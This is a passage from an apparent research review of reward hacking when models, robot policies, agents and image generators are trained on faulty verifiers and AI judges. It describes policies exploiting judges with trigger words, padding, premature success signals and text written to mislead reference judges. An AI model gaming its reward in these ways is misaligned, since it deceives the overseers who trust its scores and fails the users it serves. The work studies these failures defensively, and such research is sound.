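The effect of a rule also depended on the model. Accepting "python" did not harm an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, because the model never wrote the word during training. Accepting near-misses made the same model collapse at most tolerances, whereas the other two models had only plateaued.

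The trigger's reliability also matters. When the verifier accepted wrong "python" answers only 80% of the time, Qwen started to collapse but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the trigger at all. This makes sense because a trigger that works half the time earns more reward than the average attempt only while the verifier rejects most attempts, and even then correct answers earn twice as much.

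(A trigger that always works never has this disadvantage, which may be why the policy kept using "python" even as its true accuracy fell to almost zero.)

### How often must a perfect checker step in?

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty verifier with the perfect one on some training steps. For near-misses and "Certainly", doing this on one step in ten was enough to prevent the plateau, though learning was slower than normal. For "python", doing it on one step in ten only slowed the collapse slightly, and they had to use the perfect verifier on every second step to prevent it.

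Even when the intervention worked, the policy usually kept the bad habit, and the false-accept rate still rose to nearly 100%. Once every attempt contains "Certainly", the faulty verifier gives them all the same score and has no further effect on training. The policy then learns only on the steps with the perfect checker, which rewards correct arithmetic whether or not the answer starts with "Certainly". This doesn't work for "python" because the habit interferes with solving the problem, and the faulty steps keep reinforcing it.

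With 256 attempts per step, checking one step in ten takes 12,800 perfect verdicts over the run, and checking one in two takes 64,000. Perfect verdicts are easy to get in arithmetic, but people mostly use AI judges for tasks where they are hard to get, so checking half of the steps will rarely be practical.

### Errors that many prompts share

The word "Certainly" gets wrong answers accepted on every problem, while a misprint in an answer key does so on only one. This difference matters because, as Li and colleagues show, a policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns on one also affects its answers to others.

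Suppose the policy gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every prompt, and the verifier accepts it on a fraction $u$ of them. Let $V$ again be the share of all attempts that the verifier accepts, and assume it is the same on every prompt. The wrong answer gets an advantage of $1-V$ where the verifier accepts it and $-V$ where the verifier rejects it (ignoring the division by the standard deviation). On average, that comes to

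$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V.$$

The wrong answer becomes more common only if the share of prompts on which the judge accepts it is larger than the policy's overall pass rate. If the policy passes 50% of the time, training suppresses an error the judge accepts on 10% of prompts and amplifies one it accepts on all of them. This threshold rises as the policy improves. If the policy gives the wrong answer mostly on prompts where the judge accepts it, those prompts count for more, and even an error accepted on fairly few prompts can become more common.

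One experiment used a tiny transformer and 64 single-digit multiplication problems. On each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. The experiment varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, which doesn't change the false-accept rate when every wrong answer is counted equally.

Before training, about 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0%, with a range of 2% to 56% across ten runs, and accuracy was 84.0%. The contrast was much larger with GRPO, where the share fell by 10 points when each problem had its own wrong answer and rose by 66 points when all problems had the same one.

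Li and colleagues then gave each problem its own copy of the model, so that nothing learned on one problem could affect another. The effect of sharing the wrong answer disappeared, which is strong evidence for their explanation.

They also compared two repairs to a verifier with both kinds of error. Each repair removed 64 errors, so the two would look equal by error count. Removing the one wrong answer that the verifier accepted on all 64 problems led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing 64 separate wrong answers led to 90.9%. With a larger learning rate, the difference grew to 38 points.

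The learning rate changed the size of the difference, and at the highest rates, training amplified even the isolated errors. Because the model could only give two-digit answers, a shared error here means an identical wrong answer. A language model could make the same kind of mistake in different words. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models trained on their own majority votes. Errors specific to one prompt largely canceled out across a batch, while training reinforced patterns that many prompts shared.

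### Which of a real judge's errors does a policy find first?

Gupta and Joshi report that some language-model judges accept empty or contentless answers. But a policy can exploit this error only if it sometimes produces such answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) propose multiplying how often the untrained policy produces each kind of answer by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and they call the product *exposure*.

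One study trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on math problems in 36 runs, using seven judges. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the runs, and in all 12 the first error it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the judge's false-accept rate would have been right in 6 of those 12. For ten further runs, the researchers recorded their predictions before training, and nine were correct.

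All of the exploitation happened on hard problems, which fits with the very large advantage GRPO gives a single false accept in a group of failures.

The main limitation is that Lyu and colleagues first had to fine-tune the policy on the bad answers. Without that fine-tuning, the model produced them only 19 times in 174,760 attempts and didn't exploit the judge within 300 steps. So a judge's most glaring errors may do little harm to a policy that almost never triggers them, at least in a short training run.

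Exposure also predicts only the first error the policy learns. In several runs, a different error later replaced it, and each time the judge accepted the new error more often than the first. Once nearly every attempt in a group makes the same error, only an error that the judge accepts more reliably can score above the group's average.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a setup for adding known biases to a judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two.

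### A weak judge and a strong judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. They planted no errors in their experiments. Each question had a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. The judge was either the relatively weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

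Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers against the same criteria. The researchers looked at *newly credited* criteria, those the training judge marked as met but hadn't 25 steps earlier. They counted a new credit as false if all three panel models rejected it.

| Training judge | Subject | Signed gap before training | New credits that were false |
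|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | +3.5 points | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | +15.4 points | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | +1.6 points | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | +3.1 points | 19–28%, no upward trend |

(The signed gaps treat the panel's majority vote as the true score.)

GPT-4o-mini was only slightly optimistic about the untrained policy's medical answers, but by the end of training, about two-thirds of the new credits it gave in medicine were false. The share started near 39% and rose by about 25 points with the larger 14B and 32B policies as well.

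These percentages don't directly measure how much the policy exploited the judge. If a judge grades a borderline criterion inconsistently, some of its errors will look like new credits even when the policy hasn't changed. This could account for much of the steady 15% to 28% false share with the stronger judge. The share can also rise because real progress slows, even if the number of false credits stays the same. For example, if 39 of 100 new credits are false and the number of genuine ones then falls from 61 to 21, the false share rises from 39% to 65%.

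Other evidence still suggests that the policy got worse. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising while the panel's leveled off. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias would shift a judge's scores by a constant, so a growing gap between two judges is a better sign of exploitation than a large gap. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain.

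Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each false credit and sorted the 53,447 explanations into three main groups. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29.4% it accepted something related to the criterion but not specific enough. Judges of trivia answers and robot videos accept much the same kinds of near-misses. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

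A better judge didn't fix every problem, because the rubrics were also incomplete. After training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less accurate and less relevant. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, so adding material usually raised the score. A judge that marked every criterion correctly would still reward the added material, so this problem is separate from optimism in applying the criteria.

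### When the policy learns to mislead the stronger judge too

Checking a weak judge against a stronger one works only if the policy hasn't learned to mislead both. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the policy had learned to mislead both.

The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, which ran from 0 to 9. Some of the smaller models gave a score immediately, while others, the reasoning judges, were trained to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning before giving a score. They then used these smaller judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps.

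Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, but their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. This happened with judges from 1.7B to 14B parameters, and using a larger judge mainly delayed it.

When policies were trained with reasoning judges, their scores from the reference judge kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with a 4B reasoning judge, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked. Instead, it consistently produced text that misled the judge into giving a high score. The reference judge also gave this text high scores, even after the researchers added specific warnings to its prompt.

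The same policy also outscored Gemini 2.5 on the creative writing prompts in Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The policy scored 89.6% and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%, but a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86.2%. The other two policies did worse on the benchmark than Llama.

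One likely reason the trick transferred is that the reasoning judges had copied the reference judge's blind spots along with its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that imitation step, the policies again did well only with their training judge. The 4B judge agreed with the reference almost equally either way, scoring 85.9 with imitation and 85.1 without, on a scale where 100 is perfect. A 14B judge that didn't reason agreed more, at 87.8. Agreement on ordinary answers was therefore a poor predictor of what the policy would learn.

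Copying can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 had no part in the training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports similar transfer on grade-school math, where an answer key shows which answers are correct. Qwen3-4B answered problems without showing its reasoning and judged its own answers without the key. It was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted, using Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of answers instead of GRPO's group comparison.

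The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Other judges also became more likely to accept the policy's wrong answers:

| Judge | False-accept rate before | False-accept rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

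When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy barely changed. This suggests the judge's errors, not the training method, caused the problem.

The damage also depended on how often the policy was wrong. A judge can overstate the success rate by at most the share of answers that are wrong, which was about 80% here. When Qwen3-4B could write out its reasoning, it started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points.

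## What happens when robots, agents and image generators are trained on vision-language judges?

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, a task called Assemble-Nut. After every step, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B looked at frames of the attempt and output 1 if it judged the task complete and 0 otherwise, and this was the only reward used in training. The reward rose during training, but in five runs the arm never put the nut on the peg. The judge was outputting 1 too early, for example while the arm was still picking up the nut. Raising the reward without doing the task is known as *reward hacking*.

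On clips from successful demonstrations, this judge accepted 5.3% of those in which the nut wasn't yet on the peg and only 0.6% of those in which it was. J is therefore slightly negative (−0.05), so if these rates held in training, finishing the task would have earned less reward than leaving it unfinished. The judge would be optimistic overall (a positive signed gap) only on a set where fewer than about 5% of the clips showed a finished task. A judge can be pessimistic on most test sets and still be hacked through its few false accepts.

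Scoring every step made the problem worse, because the policy could collect reward many times in one attempt. Gumbsch and colleagues chose this setup to make the hacking easy to see. In their other experiments, the judge scored each attempt once, at the end.

### Rewriting the judge's instruction

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, keeps the same judge but rewrites the task instruction in its prompt. It needs 3 to 10 demonstrations, with labels showing when the task is complete. The method cuts each demonstration off at every step, so a 100-step recording gives 100 clips. A second model then sees the current instruction, its error rates, one labelled demonstration and five clips that the judge got wrong, and it writes a new instruction. The new instruction replaces the old one if it has a higher score on the clips:

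$$\text{score}=(1-\text{false-accept rate})+0.01\times(1-\text{false-reject rate}).$$

The search repeats this 100 times. The score weights false accepts 100 times as heavily as false rejects, so a judge that always answers "no" scores 1.00, almost as high as a perfect judge, which scores 1.01. A judge that accepts every success but also 2% of the unfinished clips scores 0.99, so it ranks below the one that always answers "no". Once the search found an instruction that always produced a "no", it rarely recovered. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran it ten times per task, using two different models to write the instructions, and kept the best result.

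These are the judge's error rates before and after on the four tasks for which they published them:

| Task | False accepts before | False accepts after | False rejects before | False rejects after | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickPlace-Can | 26.1% | 0% | 0% | 31.2% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| NutAssembly-Square | 1.4% | 0% | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% | 0% | 99.4% | 85.1% | −0.05 | 0.15 |
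| Stick-Pull | 0% | 0% | 100% | 58.7% | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The new instructions led to better policies across the four tasks, even though J fell on two of them. On PickPlace-Can, the original judge accepted every success and had the higher J, but the policy trained on it performed poorly. J predicts the strength of the learning signal when errors are random. Here the false accepts came at a predictable moment, before the can was in place, so the policy could learn to produce them.

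The rates after rewriting are only a rough guide to what happened in training, because they come from the same few demonstrations that the search used. They also include a false reject for every clip that ends just after the task is complete, when the gripper may still be holding the object. In the later training runs, the judge gave its verdict only after the whole attempt ended, so it may have recognized more successes than the table suggests.

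On Stick-Pull, the original judge rejected everything. Rewriting helped there by making the judge less strict, so the method's benefit doesn't come only from removing false accepts.

The published success rates are mostly learning curves, but the main results are clear:

- In MetaWorld, the simulated benchmark that includes Assemble-Nut and Stick-Pull, policies trained on the true reward peaked at roughly 60% to 80%. Rewriting the instruction raised success rates by up to 40%, and on one task, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the policy came close to the one trained on the true reward.
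- On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction. It was on par with training on a hand-written success check.

Replacing the 8B judge with a 32B one did not substantially improve results on the two tasks tested, and asking the judge to explain its verdict made the policies worse.

The rewritten instructions often explicitly rule out declaring success too early. For PickPlace-Can, the new instruction requires the can to sit stably in its compartment with the gripper still and no longer touching it. Other instructions are less sensible. One for closing a box has the judge check whether the gripper has lifted the box off the table and whether a green dot is visible on top, but doesn't mention the lid. Policies trained with it did about as well as those trained with other instructions, but a policy that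 trained for longer might learn to lift the box without closing it.

Every unfinished clip comes from a demonstration that was about to succeed, so none shows a nut dropped beside the peg or a can left in the wrong container. The clips are well suited to correcting early acceptance, but a false-accept rate of zero on them is little evidence that the judge would reject other failures.

### Earlier evidence from games

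Early results were more encouraging. A 2023 DeepMind study, *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents on scores from CLIP-type models, which measure how well an image matches a text. The agents showed no reward hacking within the training budget, though a policy may need more training to find an error it rarely triggers.

Huang, Liu and colleagues found the opposite in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024). Their agents played three games that very rarely give reward, including Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and collects keys. A CLIP-type model gave extra reward when the agent's recent behavior matched an instruction such as "climb down the middle ladder".

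The extra reward didn't help. In Minigrid, a game about visiting objects in order, agents trained with two versions of it scored 12.4 and 19.4, compared with 24.9 for agents that got only the game's own reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents with the extra reward did about the same or slightly worse, and they also got rewarded for falling off cliffs.

Huang and colleagues trace this to how the model compares behavior with text. Its scores depend more on shared words and objects than on outcomes, and they depend little on the order of events. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine can get a high score for just picking up the tool. The scores stayed high when the researchers reversed recordings, cut them short or negated the instructions.

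To isolate the effect of false accepts, they replaced the model with simulated rewards that read the agent's position directly from the game:

| Extra reward | Agents that reached the exit | Area under the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Accurate | 100% | 0.608 |
| Also gives some reward for being near a target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Rewards instructions completed out of order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

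So false accepts were worse than no extra reward. In the last row, agents kept heading for the exit door because the final instruction was "walk left to the door". They had skipped the earlier step of getting the key, so they couldn't open it.

Huang and colleagues treat the "none" row as a judge that rejects everything, and conclude that false accepts do more harm than false rejects. The comparison is biased toward that conclusion because all four agents also got a bonus for exploring new places. With neither the bonus nor any extra reward, no agent reached the exit. A judge that rejects everything is harmless when something else guides the policy. In the Demo2Reward experiments, however, the judge supplied all the reward, and a policy can't learn from constant rejection.

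They also report that one reward model had a precision of 98% on test data, meaning that 98% of the behavior it accepted was correct, and that agents trained on it still did badly. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because the game was Crafter, an open-ended survival game in which following a fixed list of instructions was itself a handicap.

In most later work, a vision-language model judges directly whether an attempt succeeded, often only after the attempt ends. When only the end is scored, a system earns no reward for reaching a promising state and then failing. The judge still has to tell a finished task from a nearly finished one.

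### Errors in both directions on real robots

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether more accurate judges lead to better robot policies. Their judges watch a whole attempt and rate its final state from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). The researchers trained policies on three simulated tasks, using judges of varying accuracy. The correlation between the judge's accuracy and the policy's success was 0.83.

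They then built a benchmark of 2,831 real-robot videos and tested 22 judges on it. Their own model, RoboReward 8B, was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.665 points. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, came eleventh at 0.906. Finally, the team used both to train a real arm on two new tasks and ran 20 trials of each resulting policy:

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
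|---|---|---|
| *Policy before training* | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

The order matches the benchmark, and the gap on the monkey task is large even for 20 trials. But the average error ignores direction, so neither the benchmark nor the correlation shows whether optimism or pessimism did the damage. The examples that Lee and colleagues give for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 include both:

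- The gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the judge gave 5 out of 5.
- The robot opened the drawer, but the judge gave 2 out of 5.
- The robot held the monkey above the towel without putting it down, and the judge gave 5 out of 5.

When the researchers asked the model to describe the first video, it wrote that the gripper closed around the handle and dragged the box. For the second, its description stopped before the drawer opened. They suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. That could produce either kind of error, depending on where the story ends. (The later 1.6 version mostly made false rejects when it judged simulated grasping.)

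Robot judges might be optimistic partly because most recorded robot data shows successes. Lee and colleagues made failures from these recordings by pairing a video with a different instruction or cutting it short. Training their smaller 4B judge without either kind raised its average error from 0.845 to 1.450. The made-up failures helped on test videos whose failures the team had made in the same way, although people had checked the labels. They didn't help on RoboArena, the part of the benchmark with naturally occurring failures, where the error was 0.806 with them and 0.797 without them. This weakens the evidence for the method.

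Doing well on this benchmark also didn't guarantee good training results elsewhere. When Gumbsch and colleagues used RoboReward to train policies in their simulated tasks, the policies didn't learn anything useful. The researchers tried three ways of converting RoboReward's scores into rewards on two of the tasks, and none led to consistent success. They suspect that a judge trained on real video transfers poorly to simulated video.

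### Accepting only confident verdicts

Another way to make a judge stricter is to use its internal probabilities. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train a robot policy inside a learned video simulator. A fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B judges the generated videos, and the policy learns to imitate the attempts that the judge accepts.

With this method, false accepts do more harm than false rejects. The policy learns to copy the actions in a wrongly accepted failure, while a wrongly rejected success only drops out of the training data, and the simulator can generate more successes. GRPO is different because it also pushes the policy away from rejected attempts.

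The researchers labelled 40 attempts by hand and compared the labels with the judge's direct yes/no answers:

| | Judge said success | Judge said failure |
|---|---|---|
| True success | 15 | 7 |
| True failure | 8 | 10 |

Guo and colleagues call these answers overly optimistic. The signed gap is small, since the judge reported 23 successes and there were 22. But 8 of the 23 attempts it accepted (35%) were failures, and the policy would have imitated all of them. For this kind of training, the share of accepted attempts that are failures matters more than the signed gap.

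To fix this, they counted an attempt as a success only when the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report a significant drop in false accepts on the same 40 attempts. But the sample included only 18 failures, so even the original false-accept rate, measured at 44%, could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 66%. A threshold also can't remove false accepts when the judge gives "yes" a high probability.

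After two rounds of training, the policy's average success rate on five real-robot tasks rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. A policy that imitated only successful real attempts reached 75.2%, so the simulated data helped. But Guo and colleagues didn't train a policy without the threshold, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the stricter judge.

The simulator itself was also tested for optimism by replaying the actions from 50 short real clips and checking whether each generated video showed the right outcome. A simulator fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations showed 11 of the 20 real failures as successes. After further training on the policy's own attempts, including failures, it showed only 1 of the 20 as a success, but the number of real successes it showed as failures rose from 2 to 4 out of 30.

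### Ignoring the agent's own account

Computer-using agents can mislead a judge through their written accounts as well as through what is on the screen. The lenient judges in OSReward relied heavily on those accounts. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) had already removed them from the judge's input when training agents to operate Ubuntu and Android.

Their judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, sees the task and every screenshot, but none of the agent's statements. It judges each attempt four times with some randomness, and the agent gets a reward only if all four verdicts are "success". To test these choices, the team compared different versions of the judge with human labels and then trained an agent with each. They did this on tasks involving a web browser, an email program and a video player:

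| What the judge saw | Precision | Successes accepted | Agent's success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's statements | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, with four unanimous votes | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

The ratio of reported successes to true ones equals the share of true successes the judge accepts divided by its precision. With the agent's statements, the judge would report about 68% more successes than there were, compared with 15% more without them. With voting, it would report 17% fewer, so the best of the three judges for training was pessimistic overall, although almost 4 in 10 of the attempts it accepted were failures.

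Yang and colleagues conclude that false accepts do more harm than false rejects. Their results give this some support, since the agent's success rate rose with the judge's precision and fell as the judge accepted more of the real successes. But the success rates differed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and they report no margin of error for this comparison. Changing the judge's input also changed which attempts it got wrong, not just how many.

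Voting works best on errors that the judge makes inconsistently. If a judge accepts a certain failure 30% of the time, requiring four unanimous votes reduces the acceptance rate to less than 1%. If it accepts a failure 90% of the time, the same rule still accepts it about 66% of the time. A policy most easily learns to exploit these consistent errors, because the judge rewards them almost every time.

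With the full method, one agent, UI-TARS-7B, improved from 17.7% to 20.2% on the OSWorld benchmark.

### Images that score well but look wrong

Image generators trained by reinforcement learning have a similar problem. In January 2026, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* examined two common types of reward, one that predicts how much people will like an image and one that checks whether the image matches the prompt. With both types, generators learned to produce images that scored well but looked unrealistic and had visible artifacts. Combining several rewards only partly solved the problem. Adding a small model trained to detect artifacts worked better.

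A prompt-matching reward would allow this because it can give clean and distorted pictures the same score. If the prompt asks for two dogs and a red ball, and the judge checks only for those objects, a picture in which one dog has five legs gets full marks. Training then does nothing to favor clean pictures. If exaggerating the dogs also makes them easier for the judge to detect, training will favor distortion.

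Unlike a judge that wrongly marks a nut as being on a peg, this judge may apply its criteria correctly, but the criteria leave out part of what makes an image good. The medical rubrics that rewarded longer but less accurate answers had the same problem. The criteria are incomplete, so making the judge stricter about dogs and balls wouldn't fix the legs.

### The failures that recur

The best-documented failure is stopping at a promising intermediate state. The Assemble-Nut policy collected reward without finishing the task, and the agents in Montezuma's Revenge went to a door they couldn't open. Partial successes are easy to exploit because they are common early in training. An untrained arm will grasp a nut many times before it first gets one onto a peg.

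A closely related failure is that judges reward work that only looks finished. In a single frame, the monkey held above the towel resembles a completed task, and a distorted picture can contain everything the prompt asked for. The image generators clearly learned to exploit this. For the robot, the evidence shows only that the judge made the error. Lee and colleagues don't report whether the policy learned to hover, although its poor result on the monkey task would be consistent with that.

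There is less direct evidence that training on these judges teaches agents to falsely claim to have completed tasks. Yang and colleagues show that an agent's statements mislead the judge, but didn't measure whether the agent trained with those statements made more false claims.

OSWorld includes 30 impossible tasks, which the agent should report as impossible. The success rates in Yang and colleagues' main results imply that UI-TARS-7B handled about 90% of these correctly before training and only about 70% afterwards, even though it improved on the possible tasks. Aguvis-7B, a weaker agent, stayed at about 10%. The researchers suggest that false accepts may have made the agent overconfident, or that the judge didn't know the software well enough to recognize an impossible task. Hiding the agent's statements may also have contributed, since a correct refusal can look the same on screen as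 giving up.

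## What does a policy learn from a pessimistic judge?

A policy gains nothing from triggering false rejects, so if a judge rejects correct answers that share some feature, training makes that feature rarer, and the policy usually ends up giving correct answers in another form. The false-reject rate then falls during training. An optimistic judge's false-accept rate tends to rise, because the policy can gain reward by triggering false accepts.

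For example, suppose that 5% of a policy's outputs are correct in a form the judge accepts, 15% are correct in a form it always rejects, and 80% are wrong. As before, suppose also that training repeatedly doubles the odds of accepted outputs relative to rejected ones:

| | Before training | After five doublings | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 5% | 63% | 100% |
| Correct but rejected | 15% | 6% | 0% |
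| Wrong and rejected | 80% | 31% | 0% |
| True success rate | 20% | 69% | 100% |
| False-reject rate | 75% | 9% | 0% |

With a perfect judge, the true success rate would be 89% after five doublings. The false rejects cost time, but not final accuracy.

This good outcome depends on the 5%. If the judge rejects every attempt at a prompt, all the scores are equal and the policy learns nothing from that group. If it never credits success on a whole category of prompts, the policy gets no training signal there, however long training lasts. When the policy finds another form that the judge accepts, the new form may be worse in a way the judge doesn't measure.

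### Rejecting a format or a language

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic false rejects in the same arithmetic setup they used for false accepts. One verifier rejected correct answers if the output contained the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed equation, which was the most common formatting pattern in training with a perfect checker. Another rejected correct answers that lacked the marker. True accuracy at the end of training was:

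| Correct answers that the verifier rejected | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Those with the marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Those without the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| A random half of them | 84.1% | 80.0% |

When the verifier rejected the marker, both policies stopped using it and then learned the arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect checker. For OLMo, rejecting the marker did much less harm than rejecting a random half of the correct answers, presumably because a policy can't learn to avoid random rejections the way it can learn to avoid a format.

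It is less clear why OLMo did worse when the verifier required the marker, since training with a perfect checker favors the marker anyway. The researchers describe the effect of systematic false rejects as a delay. OLMo might have caught up after more than 500 steps, but we can't tell from its final score.

In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer that an automatic language detector classified as English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, but the rejection rate dropped quickly and the policies improved, though after a longer delay than with the format rule. GRPO helps a policy escape because it strongly reinforces even a rare way of getting accepted. If the verifier accepts only one attempt in a group of four, that attempt gets an advantage of +1.73.

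Qwen escaped by learning to answer in Chinese, and OLMo by inserting repetitive English words into its answers, which made the language detector misidentify the language. The true reward checks only the arithmetic, so it doesn't penalize either habit, but either habit would make the answers worse for a person who asked the question in English. A policy can therefore learn odd behavior from a pessimistic judge without a drop in its measured performance.

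Answering in Chinese also protected Qwen from another verifier error. When the verifier also accepted wrong answers containing "Certainly", but still rejected anything in English, Qwen's training was only delayed, because its Chinese answers didn't contain the word. OLMo's performance collapsed completely under the same rules.

Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to put their final answer in the box that a math checker looks for, which is one of the most harmless ways to adapt to format-based false rejects. But these false rejects can also lower a policy's score. In one experiment they cite, a policy scored 20.4 after training with false rejects and 31.2 when the training algorithm corrected for them.

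### When the rejections fall on one language

In *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026) found a natural example of false rejects tied to a format. They had three models answer 80 grade-school math problems in English, Japanese and Chinese, eight times each, and scored the answers with an exact-match checker. The checker never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected 64.2% of Qwen3-8B's correct Japanese answers, compared with 12.2% in English and 7.3% in Chinese. In 307 of the 308 rejected Japanese answers, the model had put the number in angle brackets.

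They conclude that training on this checker would suppress correct reasoning in Japanese, which may be too pessimistic. GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt, so it would mostly compare Japanese answers with brackets to Japanese answers without them, and the policy could learn to drop the brackets. A bigger risk is that the checker rejects every attempt at many Japanese prompts, so the policy learns less from those prompts than from prompts in other languages. The policy might also start answering Japanese prompts in another language, much as Qwen switched to Chinese.

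Their own training runs are too small to settle this. In one, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 73.5% on 17 test prompts, and from 75.0% to 87.5% on the Japanese ones, with no sign of suppression. But the gap in the checker's error rate between the best and worst language grew from 41.7 to 50.0 points. In another run, all the attempts within each group got the same reward in all five logged steps, so the policy learned nothing. The researchers attribute this to false rejects, but a perfect checker would also give equal rewards if the attempts were all right or all wrong.

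### How common are false rejects in practice?

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked for false rejects in a dataset of more than 250,000 math problems. A 7B reasoning model answered each problem four times, and a widely used rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, compared its final answers with the answer key. The checker rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models rechecked these and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The team reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand and confirmed all but one.

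The 38.5% is the share of the checker's rejections that were mistakes. The model gave about a million answers in total, so if nearly all the accepted ones were right, the false-reject rate (the share of correct answers that the checker rejected) was only around 10%. False rejects make up a large part of the rejections because the model usually got the problems right.

The most common cause of mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, such as "odd" where the key said "any odd number of participants". Next came formatting, such as a missing degree sign, and then notation, such as *k* < −5 instead of the interval (−∞, −5). The problem was worst in CN_K12, one of the dataset's sources, where more than half of the rejections were mistakes. Some cases are debatable because the team also counted rounding differences, accepting 1.3% as a match for a key of 1.27%.

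Unlike in the arithmetic experiments, a policy can't avoid these errors with one change of style, because the accepted form depends on how the answer was written in the key, which the policy never sees. This may be why false rejects remained common throughout training when the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 hard problems. On average, they made up about 20% of all attempts.

They also removed some of the training signal. At one point early in training, the checker rejected all eight attempts for 50% of the prompts, while the language models rejected all eight for only 35%. So for about 15% of prompts, the policy had found at least one right answer and got no credit for it. This gap narrowed later in training.

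Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that false rejects slow learning, but it works only if the policy trained with false rejects trails one trained without them by the same amount at two consecutive steps, which would mean that both are improving equally fast. The proof also measures how far the policy moves in a step, not how much it improves. The lost signal in the training runs is better evidence.

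### What does rechecking the rejections gain?

The team's remedy, TinyV, is a 1.5B language model that rechecks an answer only when the rule-based checker rejects it. This adds about 6% to the cost of training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without it, and also trained a third policy on problems from another dataset, DeepScaleR, whose answers are easy to check:

| Training | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
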